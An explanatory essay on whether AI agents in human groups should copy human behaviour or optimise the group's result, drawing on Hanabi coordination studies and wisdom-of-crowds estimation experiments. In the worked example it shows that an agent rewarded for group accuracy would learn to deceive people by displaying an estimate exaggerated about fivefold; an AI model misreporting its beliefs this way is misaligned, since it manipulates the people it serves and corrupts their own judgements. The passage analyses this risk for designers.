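# AI agents in human groups: copying human behaviour or optimising the group's result

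## The two design aims and what separates them

A mixed group consists of people and artificial agents whose joint result depends on all of them. Examples include traffic in which some cars drive themselves, and a person and a program playing a cooperative card game. A designer can fit the agent to the way people behave, or tune it so that the whole group does well. Researchers have pursued both aims, which often call for different agents.

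Suppose that five people each write down how many beads a large jar holds. They then see one another's answers and may revise their own. A sixth member is a program, and somebody has to give it a rule for revising. Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, ran a sequential version of this exercise in France and Japan. Each person saw an average of one or three earlier answers, and the researchers slipped artificial members into the sequence without telling anyone. They described every revision with one number, S, the person's sensitivity to social influence. If E₁ is the first estimate and I is the average of the others' answers, the revised estimate is

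E₂ = E₁^(1−S) × I^S

The average is a geometric mean, which suits quantities that people judge by order of magnitude. A person with S = 0 keeps their first answer, and one with S = 1 adopts the group's. Someone with S = 1/3 who first answers 1,000 and then sees a group answer of 8,000 moves to 2,000. The median S in the experiment was 0.34, which is stubborn only when the others' information deserved more weight.

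The designer of the sixth member could set S to 0.34, so that the program revises like a typical person. But if all six first answers are equally trustworthy and their errors are unrelated, the program's best guess gives each answer equal weight. This requires S = 5/6, which moves an answer of 1,000 to about 5,700. The best value for the group may differ from both, because it depends on how the five people revise.

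### Three objectives

A policy is the complete rule for what an agent does in each situation, or for how likely it is to take each action. In the jar example, S is almost the whole policy. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to what happens, such as minus the size of the group's error. In reinforcement learning, a program acts many times, usually in simulation, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. The return is the expected total reward over one run of the task. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) write J(π, π′) for the return when two policies, π and π′, play together. When the agent plays with people instead, this becomes J(π, h), the group's result when the agent follows π and the people behave according to h.

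To build an imitation agent, the designer chooses π to minimise D(π, h), the distance between the agent's actions and recorded human actions in the same situations. This objective does not include J. The usual method is behaviour cloning, which *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) treats as ordinary supervised learning. The program is trained on recorded situations, each paired with the action a person took, and learns to predict the action from the situation.

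In self-play, the designer maximises J(π, π), the result when copies of the agent fill every seat, and uses no human data. Programs reached superhuman strength in chess and Go this way.

A designer can also maximise J(π, ĥ), where ĥ is a human model, a fitted predictor of what people do. A policy that reaches the maximum is a best response to ĥ. Carroll and colleagues did this in a cooking game by treating a cloned human model as part of the simulated environment. Self-play and best-response training both produce group-optimised agents, but they make different assumptions about who the agent's partners will be.

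Best-response training therefore needs a model of people, and that model is often a behaviour clone. A clone can also be the agent itself rather than its training partner, and the two uses give very different results. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have a limited supply of hints. The top score is 25, and a third mistake ends the game with a score of 0. Each agent played 1,000 games with simulated human players that the team had built from more than 100,000 recorded human games. The team also tested how well each agent predicted moves in human games it had not seen.

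| Agent, two-player Hanabi | Mean score (of 25) | Error in predicting human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour clone | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Off-belief learning (no human data) | 21.04 | 1.33 |

The clone predicts human moves best but scores lowest with the stand-ins for human players. The best response scores nine times as high, though it predicts human moves very poorly. However, the clone had only 1,858 games to learn from, and unfamiliar positions are dangerous in a game where three mistakes wipe out the score. Clones trained on the full collection scored about 19 when they played with themselves, so the first clone's 2.12 reflects scarce data more than a weakness of imitation itself. Off-belief learning, a form of training that discourages arbitrary private signals, beat the best response without any human data. That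 advantage may depend on the weak clone, since the best response reached 22.59 with a clone of the full collection.

### Why copy people

Groups rely on conventions, and an agent that copies people learns theirs. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, define a convention as one of several possible equilibria in a coordination game. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only their own policy. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, and self-play may settle on either. In their traffic game, ten simulated drivers learned to keep to different sides of the road in different training runs. Each group of drivers did well on its own but worse when the researchers mixed it with drivers from an incompatible run. *NestRL* (2026) reports that agents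 from separate training runs sometimes failed to coordinate even when they had settled on the same recipe.

A related reason to copy human behaviour is that people should find it easier to anticipate an agent that moves as they do. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters in which one person steered a pedestrian and another a car towards the same crossing. In the smoothest encounters it was clear early on who would pass first, while in collisions this stayed uncertain until late. However, Yang and colleagues argue that neither imitation nor reward optimisation recovers the norms behind human coordination. An agent to which they gave such norms explicitly scored 43% higher than human pairs.

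Imitation also spares the designer from specifying what the group wants. If the reward covers only safe arrival, a car may learn to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, note that the engineers of one earlier self-play system had to tune nine separate reward terms to get natural driving. Recordings of human drivers already contain the unwritten norms. Their own method combines the two aims by training the car through self-play, with a penalty for straying from a policy cloned from just 30 minutes of human driving. In tests among replayed human traffic, it caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for self-play alone and 1.6% for an imitation agent that had 52 days of recordings. The replayed cars could not react to the agent, so the tests show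 only how well it fits in with recorded human driving.

### Why optimise the result

An agent that faithfully copies human behaviour reproduces human errors as well as human conventions, so it does not help where the problem is a bias that everyone in the group shares. In their review *Human-machine social systems* (2024), Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues describe a cooperative group-formation game in which bots modelled on human behaviour adapted slowly, and mixed groups did worse than people alone or bots alone. In a different coordination task, bots that acted with a little random noise, which is not how people usually play, helped groups reach a solution sooner.

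Optimisation also requires somebody to write J down, so other people can inspect it and object to it. Designers have more than one plausible J to choose from. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) distinguish five kinds of group task, each with its own criterion of success. For example, one kind requires a group to agree on a common choice, while another requires it to combine scattered judgements accurately. They also caution that a rule for learning from others can be optimal in one environment and harmful in another. An agent that is optimal for one J in one setting is therefore not necessarily good for groups in general.

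### When the two aims coincide

Suppose that a perfect copy of a typical member takes the agent's seat. The group then gets J(h, h), the result of an all-human group. A best response to h, written π*, satisfies by definition

J(π*, h) ≥ J(h, h)

The two sides are equal only if h is already a best response to h, meaning that no single member could improve the group's result by behaving differently while the rest carried on as before. Otherwise, the difference J(π*, h) − J(h, h) is how much worse the group does when the agent copies human behaviour instead of optimising the group's result. In the jar example, where the other five people revise at their usual S, the difference is zero only if the group's error is smallest when the sixth member uses that S too.

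Researchers disagree about whether real people can be expected to play an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the existing group already plays some equilibrium, so the agent only has to find it and join in. Carroll and colleagues reject this assumption because people often play suboptimally. They therefore use cloning only to build models of humans, and train the agent's own policy with reinforcement learning.

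Even where the condition holds, the group may be doing badly. People can settle on a poor convention that no one would gain by abandoning alone, and an agent that copies them is then making a best response to that poor convention. Sriraman and colleagues give the example of a new chef, who can fit in with the kitchen's division of work or try to change it for a better one. An agent trained with partners that never adapt learns only to fit in.

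Self-play carries a different risk. An agent trained this way may score far higher with a copy of itself, J(π, π), than two humans score together, J(h, h), yet score lower than both when paired with a human, J(π, h). Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which the agent picks the branch that gives the team 8 if its partner makes the matching choice. The partner errs, and the team gets 1. In a competitive game, an opponent's error would have helped the agent.

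### What the inequality leaves out

The comparison above assumes that h is fixed and known, and that J is the right measure. The cases in the following sections give reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

People adapt to the agents, so h depends on π. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 20 choose repeatedly between two identical roads, where travel time rises with the share of commuters on a road. A daily message named the less crowded road and warned that others might switch to it. All-human groups stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups, the language-model agents avoided the named road, and people increasingly took it. With 15 agents and 5 people, agents averaged 80 minutes and people 44, for an overall average of 71 minutes, compared with 60 for an even split. A human model fitted to the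 all-human groups would not have predicted this shift. People can also change their behaviour in response to a label alone. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment in which bots were better than people at eliciting cooperation until participants learned that their partner was a bot.

Models of people also contain errors, and optimising an agent against ĥ favours whatever works on ĥ, including behaviour that works only because of those errors. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language-model simulations of users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative, and they pushed back less when an exchange went wrong. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), human users were the source of 62.2% of the failures in their conversations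 with agents, whereas with simulated users the agent accounted for a larger share. Both papers concern testing rather than training, but a simulated user that is too easy to work with would mislead a designer in either case.

Finally, J may omit what people value. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) paired people with several versions of an agent in a game of catching moving targets for a joint score. A version that ignored the human player's intentions gave the best team score when targets were scarce and close to the best when they were plentiful, but people chose it in only 20% and 23% of pairings, respectively. They preferred agents that left the two players' scores more equal. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) found that the final score only weakly predicted which artificial teammate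 a person liked among 241 Hanabi players. For teams of people and robots, *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) reports that observers' preferences followed perceived warmth and competence far more closely than the time a team took to finish.

However, an agent can sometimes behave in ways people value without lowering the team's score much. In the target game, a more considerate version of the agent achieved a team score close to the top score or slightly above it, and people chose it in more than 60% of its pairings.

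## Estimation groups with stubborn members

When people revise an estimate after seeing the others' answers, researchers usually describe the change as a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − s) × own estimate + s × average of the others' estimates

The weight s is the sensitivity S from the bead-jar example, whose formula takes this form when written in logarithms. Researchers measure s by dividing how far a person moved by how far they started from the others' average. Someone who answers 100, sees an average of 140 and changes to 112 has moved 12 of the 40 units, so s = 0.3. A negative s means that the person moved away from the group, and an s above 1 means that they overshot the average. If the person's first answer was close to the average, a small change can produce an extreme value of s. In the data of Jayles and colleagues, s ran from −30 to 200, so the median is a safer summary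 than the mean.

### How far people move

Psychologists who study advice call the same ratio the weight of advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average of 0.39. What people had heard about the adviser mattered most. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was presented as poor, 37% when presented neutrally and 48% when presented as good. The true average may be a little below 0.39, because the usual calculation counts a move away from the advice as no move, and because the analysis found signs that studies with low values had gone unpublished.

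Individual studies vary more widely. The first experiment in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* gave 0.24. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, obtained 0.53, but they inferred it from how much the answers converged. The standard deviation of the answers' logarithms fell to about 0.68 of its earlier value. The same narrowing would result if everyone moved 32% of the way to the average, or if 53% of the group adopted the average and the rest did not move.

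People often choose between their own estimate and the advice instead of blending them. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated decisions to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised.

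The share of people who do not move also depends on how many of the group's answers they see and in what form. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, had 216 people answer 42 questions in groups of 12. Each person saw between 1 and 11 of the others' answers, either as a list or as a single geometric mean, and then answered again. When people saw nine answers in random order, the median s was 0, so about half of the answers did not move towards the group. More people moved after seeing an average than after seeing a list. The group's answer has the least influence when it is somewhat below the person's own. At that point, the fitted parameters imply that, with many estimates shared, about 62% of answers stay unchanged after a sorted list and 35% after an average. When the group's answer is ten times higher than that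 point, the shares fall to about 38% and 11%.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, four people and one agent each make a first estimate, see the others' estimates and revise once by the rule above. The group's answer is the mean of the five revised estimates. All errors are independent and average zero over many questions, so a member's accuracy depends only on the error variance, which is the average squared error. Each person has s = 0.3 and an error variance of 4. The agent has an error variance of 1, and its designer can choose its sensitivity, written a.

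The agent's first estimate reaches the group's answer by two routes. The agent keeps a share 1 − a of it, and its revised estimate makes up one fifth of the mean, which contributes (1 − a)/5. Each person also gives a weight of 0.3 to the average of the other four members. The agent is one of those four, so it receives 0.3/4 = 0.075 from each person and 0.3 from all of them together. A fifth of that is 0.06. The agent's total weight is therefore

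w = (1 − a)/5 + 0.06 = 0.26 − 0.2a

The four people share the remaining 1 − w equally. When errors are independent, the variance of a weighted average is the sum of each member's variance times the square of their weight. Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, use this formula for groups of any size. Here it gives

group variance = w² × 1 + 4 × ((1 − w)/4)² × 4 = w² + (1 − w)²

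An agent that copies people (a = 0.3) has a weight of w = 0.2, and the group's variance is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. If the agent never yields (a = 0), w rises to 0.26 and the variance falls to 0.615. The variance is lowest, at 0.5, when the agent has half the weight (w = 0.5) and each of the four people has 0.125. This split is best because the average of four people's estimates, each with variance 4, has a variance of 1, the same as the agent's estimate.

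If the designer swaps the variances, so that each person has a variance of 1 and the agent has a variance of 4, the formula becomes 4w² + (1 − w)²/4. The best weight for the agent is now 1/17, or about 0.059. An agent that fully adopts the others' average (a = 1) still has a weight of 0.06, very close to the best weight, because the people have seen its first estimate and moved towards it.

| Agent's behaviour | Agent's weight | Group variance, accurate agent | Group variance, inaccurate agent |
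|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people (a = 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Never yields (a = 0) | 0.26 | 0.615 | 0.407 |
| Adopts the others' average (a = 1) | 0.06 | 0.887 | 0.235 |
| Ideal weighting | 0.50 or 0.059 | 0.50 | 0.235 |

Copying people is never the best choice in this table. The best choice depends on whether the agent is more accurate than the people in its group, because refusing to yield helps the group if the agent is accurate and harms it if not.

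The accurate agent has a further problem. Even if it never yields, its weight stops at 0.26, because it supplies only a fifth of the final answer and people give it little attention. It can reach 0.5 only by misreporting. Let h be the average of the people's first estimates, x the agent's true estimate and r the estimate that it shows to the others. Adding up what the four people keep and what they take from one another gives revised estimates that sum to 3.7h + 0.3r. If the agent enters its true estimate at the end, the group's answer is

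(3.7h + 0.3r + x)/5

Setting this equal to the ideal answer, 0.5h + 0.5x, gives r = h + 5(x − h). The agent has to show people an estimate five times as far from their average as its true one. If the people average 100 and the agent believes 104, it shows 120, and the group ends at the ideal 102. (An agent that shows its true estimate and exaggerates only its final answer needs a factor of 2.2.)

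The displayed estimate, r = 5x − 4h, then has an error variance of 25 + 16 = 41, compared with 1 for the agent's private estimate. Yet rewarding the agent for the group's accuracy would train it to display this inaccurate estimate. Adding the accuracy of each person's own revised estimate to the reward would not help, because the variance of those estimates also falls, from 2.03 when the agent is honest to 1.70. To prevent this, the designer would have to score the displayed estimate itself.

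The trick requires the agent to see people's answers before showing its own. The example also keeps people's s at 0.3 however extreme the agent's number is. Jayles and colleagues found that s rises as the group's answer gets further from a person's own, up to a distance of about 2.5 orders of magnitude. In a single round, exaggeration might therefore give the agent more influence than it has in the example. Over many rounds with feedback, people would see that the displayed estimates are bad.

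Stubbornness that everybody shares does not harm the group's mean. If all five members have the same s, each first estimate has a weight of 0.2 in that mean, whatever s is. But stubbornness does make each person's revised estimate less accurate. With five equally accurate members whose first estimates have a variance of 4, a revised estimate has a variance of 2.05 at s = 0.3 and 0.8 at s = 0.8. Jayles and colleagues found a similar pattern in the sequences without hidden expert members, where the answers moved closer together after people saw the others' estimates but the group's median did not get significantly closer to the truth. Whether a low s is a fault therefore depends on whether the designer cares about the group's answer or about what each member believes afterwards.

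Tian and colleagues analyse the general case, in which members revise repeatedly over a fixed network and may be biased. Raising one member's sensitivity shifts part of that member's weight to others whom the influence can reach. Sensitivities affect the group's answer only through these weights, and many combinations of sensitivities produce the same weights. When everyone can influence everyone else, directly or indirectly, even a group of highly receptive members can reach the smallest possible bias. A member can therefore have the right influence without being stubborn in any absolute sense.

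### Resistance as a sign of knowledge

In the example, people's stubbornness (s) was unrelated to their accuracy. If informed people revise their estimates less, their stubbornness already gives those estimates some of the extra weight that an agent might otherwise try to add.

Madirolas and de Polavieja tested this with existing records of 144 people who had answered six questions about Switzerland. They calculated each person's s for each question, removed people one by one from the most yielding downwards, and took the geometric mean of the first estimates of those who remained. They kept the cut-offs at which this mean differed significantly from that of the whole group. A second method looked for a cluster of people with low s and similar answers. Neither method uses the true answer. On four of the six questions, the people who resisted influence came much closer to the truth:

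| Question | True answer | Whole group | Resisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 302 | 714 |
| Registered rapes in 2006 | 639 | 257 | 624 |
| Registered assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 | 7,699 |
| Inhabitants per square kilometre | 184 | 115 | 171–177 |

The table shows the more accurate method for each question, but nobody could have picked that method without knowing the answer. For the border, the cluster method gave only 422 to 512 km, still well above the group's 302 km. On the other two questions, neither method found a distinct set of resisters.

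Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that the resisters had reached their answers by a different method. The straight-line distance along the border is about 288 km, and the most yielding people gave answers near that figure. Anyone who had pictured the border's actual shape would have reason to ignore such a low figure, knowing it could not be right. People who had imagined a straight line knew that their answer was a rough guess, so they could accept a higher number.

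This explanation fits the finding that the resisters were mostly different people on different questions, with significant overlap between only one pair of questions. Resistance seems to have reflected what a person knew about the question more than general stubbornness. However, Jayles and colleagues found stable habits. They classified people by their first 24 answers, and on the remaining five questions, the quarter whose estimates had moved least were still about seven times as likely to keep their own estimate as to adopt the group's.

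The two teams also disagree about whether people know when they are right. In the Swiss data, selecting people by their declared confidence did not improve the estimate, and that confidence explained only 3% of the variation in s. Jayles and colleagues report that more confident people were both more accurate and less inclined to follow the group. Most people in the Swiss data declared low confidence, even those who kept their original estimates, so there were few confident people to select.

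Some apparent resisters had a low s because the group already agreed with them. In the 2021 experiment, Jayles and colleagues again found that people with below-median s had given better first estimates, and *Crowd control* reports the same. Agreement could produce this pattern, because people move least when the group's answer is already near their own, and the group's answer tends to be near the truth. Agreement cannot fully explain the results for the border question, where the resisters' typical answer was more than twice the group's. Even there, some people saw an arithmetic mean, which a few very large answers pull upwards, and they may have kept their estimate because it matched the mean they saw.

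Four questions from one data set are weak evidence for a general selection rule, especially since the group underestimated all four answers. The wider pattern is better established. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which everyone could see the same number of other members' estimates. The groups still drifted towards the more accurate people, because those people revised their estimates less while others moved towards them. An agent that treated every low s as a bias and pulled the group the other way would cancel this benefit.

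The benefit disappears when the group's information is better than what even the confident members know. In the experiment with hidden members who always gave the true answer, Jayles and colleagues found that people who kept their estimates had been the most accurate before they saw the others' answers. Once the hidden members made up 43% or more of the sequence, people who adopted the group's answer or moved past it finished closest to the truth, because those who kept their estimates had ignored better information.

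If influence is unrelated to accuracy, a stubborn member helps only by luck, and Becker and colleagues give a way to estimate the odds. A moderately influential member pulls the group's mean in the right direction if their estimate is on the same side of the mean as the truth. For a randomly chosen member, the probability of this is the share of people on that side. A stubborn member is therefore more likely to help than to harm when most people are on the truth's side of the mean, for example because a few extreme answers have dragged the mean past the truth. Harm is more likely when most people are on the other side. If the true answer is 100 and five people say 40, 40, 40, 40 and 240, the mean is 80, and four of the five would pull it further down. Even a pull in the right direction can do harm if it moves the mean by more than twice its original distance from the truth.

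### Discounting that offsets another error

People may also have a reason to discount their peers even when they know no more than their peers do. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions*, simulated groups of three that discuss an estimate aloud. In each round one member speaks, and each listener moves their own estimate a fraction of the way towards the speaker's current estimate. That fraction is the weight the listener gives that speaker.

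The team first searched for the weights that minimise the members' average final error. When all three members were equally skilled, the best weight was about 0.2 for everyone. In a group of two good estimators and one bad one, the error was lowest when the good estimators gave each other about 0.2 and the bad one nothing, while the bad one gave each of them about 0.7. These weights apply each time somebody speaks, so the 0.2 can't be compared with a value of s measured over a single revision, and it doesn't mean that people who move 34% of the way yield too much.

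The simulated members then learned their weights over 100 discussions. After each discussion, a member compared the error of their own first estimate with that of the first estimate each peer had spoken aloud. The weight for a peer went up by a fixed step if

peer's error + α < own error

and down by the same step otherwise. The number α is the social discounting bias. At α = 0 the comparison looks fair, and at higher values a peer has to be clearly better to gain influence.

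Groups did best with a moderate α above zero. At α = 0, members came to trust one another too much because they compared their own unaided guesses with the first estimates they heard from peers, who had usually improved those estimates after hearing others. This made them overestimate their peers' skill. Discounting offsets the mistake. The same mechanism makes members who speak late seem more skilled than they are, which gives them more influence over later discussions.

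No people took part in this study, and the learning rule produces the overestimate by design. But if people do both overrate their peers and discount them, an agent that tries to compensate for human bias by correcting only the discounting makes the group do worse. Having everyone write down a first estimate before the discussion would remove the overestimate, and with it this reason for discounting.

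### Telling informed from uninformed resistance

Some resistance to advice is a mistake. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way dots were moving on a screen. Each person then saw an artificial adviser's judgement and stated confidence before giving a final answer. Most of the seven advisers were built from the person's own performance, for example with the same confidence but accuracy 20 percentage points higher. The team compared each final answer with the best one that a statistical model could reach from the same information.

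People adjusted to the different advisers, but they gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence, and they lost the most when the adviser was good. In the second experiment, the team told participants how they compared with the adviser, and the errors persisted, so not knowing the adviser's quality does not explain them. An agent therefore cannot count on overcoming stubbornness by reporting its own accuracy.

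To separate the two kinds of resistance, an agent needs an independent estimate from each person and information on what that person saw before deciding whether to change it. Holding out against a group answer ten times a person's own is better evidence of knowledge than keeping an estimate the group has just confirmed. The agent would also need each person's record on similar questions. A general reputation for firmness is little help, because few of the Swiss resisters were the same from one question to the next.

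That record has to distinguish bias from scatter. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (Eger, 2018) analyses simulated groups whose members trust a peer a little more each time that peer's estimate falls within a set distance of the truth. This rule can build trust in people who make the group's average less accurate. Suppose experts are right on average but scatter widely, with a standard deviation of 10, while laypeople are on average 3 too high with a standard deviation of 1. A layperson lands within 5 of the truth about 98% of the time and an expert only 38%. Someone who can consult only one person should therefore ask a layperson, but the average of 100 experts is typically off by about 1, compared with 3 for 100 laypeople. In Eger's model, the group generally settles on a mixture of biased and unbiased opinions, which can be far from the truth if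 enough members are biased.

How much the agent must know about these biases depends on their direction. If everyone errs in the same direction, Tian and colleagues show that the group's bias is smallest when all the weight goes to the least biased members. The agent can identify these members without knowing the true answer because, if everyone guesses too high, their estimates are the lowest on average. If some members guess too high and others too low, the agent can weight them so that the biases cancel, for example by giving 1/3 of the weight to a member who is typically 6 too high and 2/3 to one who is typically 3 too low. To do this, it needs to know the relative sizes of the biases, which it can learn from questions with known answers as long as the proportions stay the same on new questions.

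Even a good record can lose its value once people know how the agent uses it. The people in the Swiss data gained nothing by appearing stubborn, but if members learn that an agent gives more weight to stubborn members, anyone who wants influence can get it by refusing to change their estimate, whether or not they know anything.

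## Correcting a shared underestimate by choosing what people see

When every member of a group guesses too low, giving more weight to the most accurate members still leaves the group's estimate too low. But if the shortfall is predictable, an algorithm can estimate the true value and move people towards it. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers tested this in *Crowd control* (2021), where an algorithm chose which of the other members' real answers each person saw before revising their own. The algorithm did not use the true value.

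### A regular error

People underestimate large quantities of many kinds, including numbers of dots, city populations and astronomical distances. The team measured the pattern across 98 questions from earlier research. For each question they took the logarithm (base 10) of every answer and compared the median, m, with the logarithm of the true value, T. The results lay close to a straight line:

m ≈ 0.9 × log T

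Without bias, the slope would be 1. Because the line relates logarithms, the proportional shortfall grows with the quantity. The typical answer is about 63 when the truth is 100, 3,980 when it is 10,000 and 251,000 when it is a million.

To reverse the error, the algorithm divides by the slope:

m′ = m / 0.9

If the true answer is 10,000, its base-10 logarithm is 4. The line predicts a median logarithm of 3.6, which corresponds to an answer of about 3,980. Dividing 3.6 by 0.9 recovers the 4. On any single question, a real group's median may fall above or below the line, so m′ is only an estimate of the truth.

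In the new experiment, the slope was 0.88 on 18 questions from the earlier research and 0.91 on 18 new ones. Underestimation also appears in unrelated work. In *Social information use in adolescents with conduct problems*, the first estimates of three groups of adolescents averaged between 68% and 74% of the true value.

### Three ways to choose the answers

The participants were 216 German students in 18 groups of 12. Each answered 36 questions, some about general knowledge, such as the population of Tokyo, and some about the number of objects in a picture, such as marbles in a jar. They then saw 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 of the other members' answers and could revise their own. In the random treatment, the algorithm picked these answers at random. In the median treatment it picked those closest to m, and in the shifted-median treatment it picked those closest to m′. In both cases it measured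 distance on a logarithmic scale. Each group went through every combination of treatment and number of answers twice.

Suppose the truth is 10,000, and twelve people answer 300; 800; 1,500; 2,000; 3,000; 3,500; 4,500; 6,000; 9,000; 12,000; 30,000; and 100,000. Their median logarithm is almost exactly 3.6, so m′ is almost exactly 4. The person who answered 2,000 has a typical sensitivity to social influence, so after seeing three answers they move a third of the way towards the geometric mean of those answers.

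| Treatment | Answers shown | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3,000; 3,500; 4,500 | 2,440 |
| Shifted-median | 6,000; 9,000; 12,000 | 3,260 |

The arithmetic mean of the twelve answers is about 14,400, well above the truth, because one person answered 100,000. The algorithm corrects an underestimate in the median.

### Gains for the group and for its members

The team expressed each error as log(answer/truth), so an answer ten times too low has an error of −1. They measured individual accuracy by the median size of these errors, ignoring direction, and collective accuracy by the distance of the median error from zero. If three people answer 1,000, 4,000 and 40,000 when the truth is 10,000, their errors are −1, −0.4 and +0.6, so the individual measure is 0.6 and the collective one is 0.4. If all three later settle on 4,000, the individual measure improves to 0.4 but the collective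 one does not change.

| Treatment | Gain in collective accuracy | Gain in individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Mild (p = 0.0002) | Substantial |
| Median | Mild (p = 0.0035), no detectable difference from random (p = 0.47) | Substantial, slightly larger than random (p = 0.028) |
| Shifted-median | Substantial, larger than random (p = 0.0018) | Substantial, slightly larger than random (p = 0.027) |

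Each p is the probability, estimated by resampling the questions, that the effect is in the opposite direction. The paper graphs the sizes of the gains but does not give percentages. *Debiasing the crowd* (Jayles and Kurvers, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that the shifted-median treatment's collective advantage was largest when people saw few answers. With 11 answers there can be no advantage, because everyone sees all the group's answers under every treatment.

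The individual gains went mostly to people who were willing to revise their estimates. The team split the answers at the median sensitivity to what people were shown. The less sensitive half, whose first estimates were more accurate, did not improve significantly in any treatment, so choosing better answers to show them did little. The more sensitive half improved enough to reach a similar accuracy.

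### Why typical answers preserve the bias

If everyone sees m and moves part of the way towards it, low answers rise and high answers fall, but nobody crosses m, so the median stays where it was. Individual answers still improve on average, because the extreme ones move closer to the middle. As Madirolas and de Polavieja point out, a biased group then clusters more tightly around the wrong value, and its members may mistake this for agreement on the right one.

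An imitation agent would have the same effect, because it would typically estimate about 3,980 when the true number is 10,000, adding another low number to those people see.

Yet collective accuracy improved a little even in the random and median treatments, because people gave more weight to others' answers when these were higher than their own. Someone in the middle of the group who sees a higher answer on one question and a lower one on the next will move up further than down, which raises the group's median. When the team removed this asymmetry from its simulation of the experiment, the simulation no longer reproduced the improvement.

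Jayles and Kurvers suggest that the asymmetry arises because people grasp very large numbers poorly but usually know that the quantities are large, so they are more likely to assume they have guessed too low than too high. They found little or no asymmetry when people saw a single answer, and more as the number of answers grew. In the companion experiment, Jayles and colleagues found that the asymmetry was stronger when people saw a full list than when they saw an average, although accuracy improved about as much either way. An algorithm that replaces a list with a summary could therefore weaken a correction that people already make on their own. However, according to *Crowd control*, a different set of questions might produce no asymmetry, or the opposite one.

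### Aiming past the truth

In the shifted-median treatment, people see answers near m′ and cover only part of the distance. With sensitivity S, a person at the median moves to

m + S × (m′ − m)

With m = 3.6, m′ = 4 and S = 0.34, the result is 3.736, or about 5,450. This is better than 3,980 but still far from 10,000. To bring this person to the truth, the algorithm would have to show answers around 60,000, which means dividing m by about 0.75 instead of 0.9.

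Jayles and Kurvers simulated groups of 12 people and found that the best divisor was 0.76. The close match with the calculation above is partly luck, because their simulation includes several other effects and the best value rose to about 0.86 in groups of more than 30. But both results support aiming too high. In the simulation, overshooting the truth did little harm, while undershooting it quickly reduced the gains.

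Dividing by 0.9 is meant to show people the truth, while dividing by 0.76 is a best response to a model of human behaviour, because it depends on how far simulated people move as well as how wrong they are. If real people moved further towards the answers shown than the simulated ones did, their estimates would end up too high. Someone who fully adopted those answers would go from 3,980 to about 55,000. The simulation suggests that such cases do little damage overall, since individual accuracy was only slightly lower at 0.76 than at 0.9, but nobody in the experiment saw answers selected using 0.76.

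A designer who wants only a good estimate from the group does not have to show people anything, because m′ is already a corrected estimate. *Crowd control* compares the shifted-median treatment with a direct correction, in which the researchers divided the logarithm of every first answer by 0.9. Both methods improved collective accuracy about equally. The direct correction made individual accuracy worse because it raises every answer, including those that are already too high. An answer of 30,000 becomes about 94,000. Selecting what people see is therefore useful mainly when the members' own beliefs matter or when they have to make the final decision.

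### Where the correction can fail

The divisor comes from earlier questions of the same kind, and the answers alone don't show whether a new question fits the pattern. If a group's median is already right at 10,000, the algorithm still targets answers near 28,000. If the group overestimates and its median is 16,000, the target rises to about 47,000, which makes the error worse. *Crowd control* proposes setting the target below the median in areas where people overestimate, but leaves this to future experiments. Even within the original set of questions, the gains were larger for very large quantities than for moderately large ones, although the underestimate was similar. The team takes this as a sign that the median alone may not describe the bias well enough.

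The formula's result also depends on the unit of measurement. If a group's median estimate of a distance is 4,000 km, the correction gives about 10,050 km. If the same people express the same belief as 4,000,000 m, it gives about 21,700 km. People may answer differently when the unit changes, and Jayles and Kurvers counted two old questions as new because they had changed the units. But a designer who takes the divisor from one set of questions still has to check that it works for quantities in other units. For estimates below 1, whose logarithms are negative, dividing the logarithm by 0.9 lowers the estimate instead of raising it.

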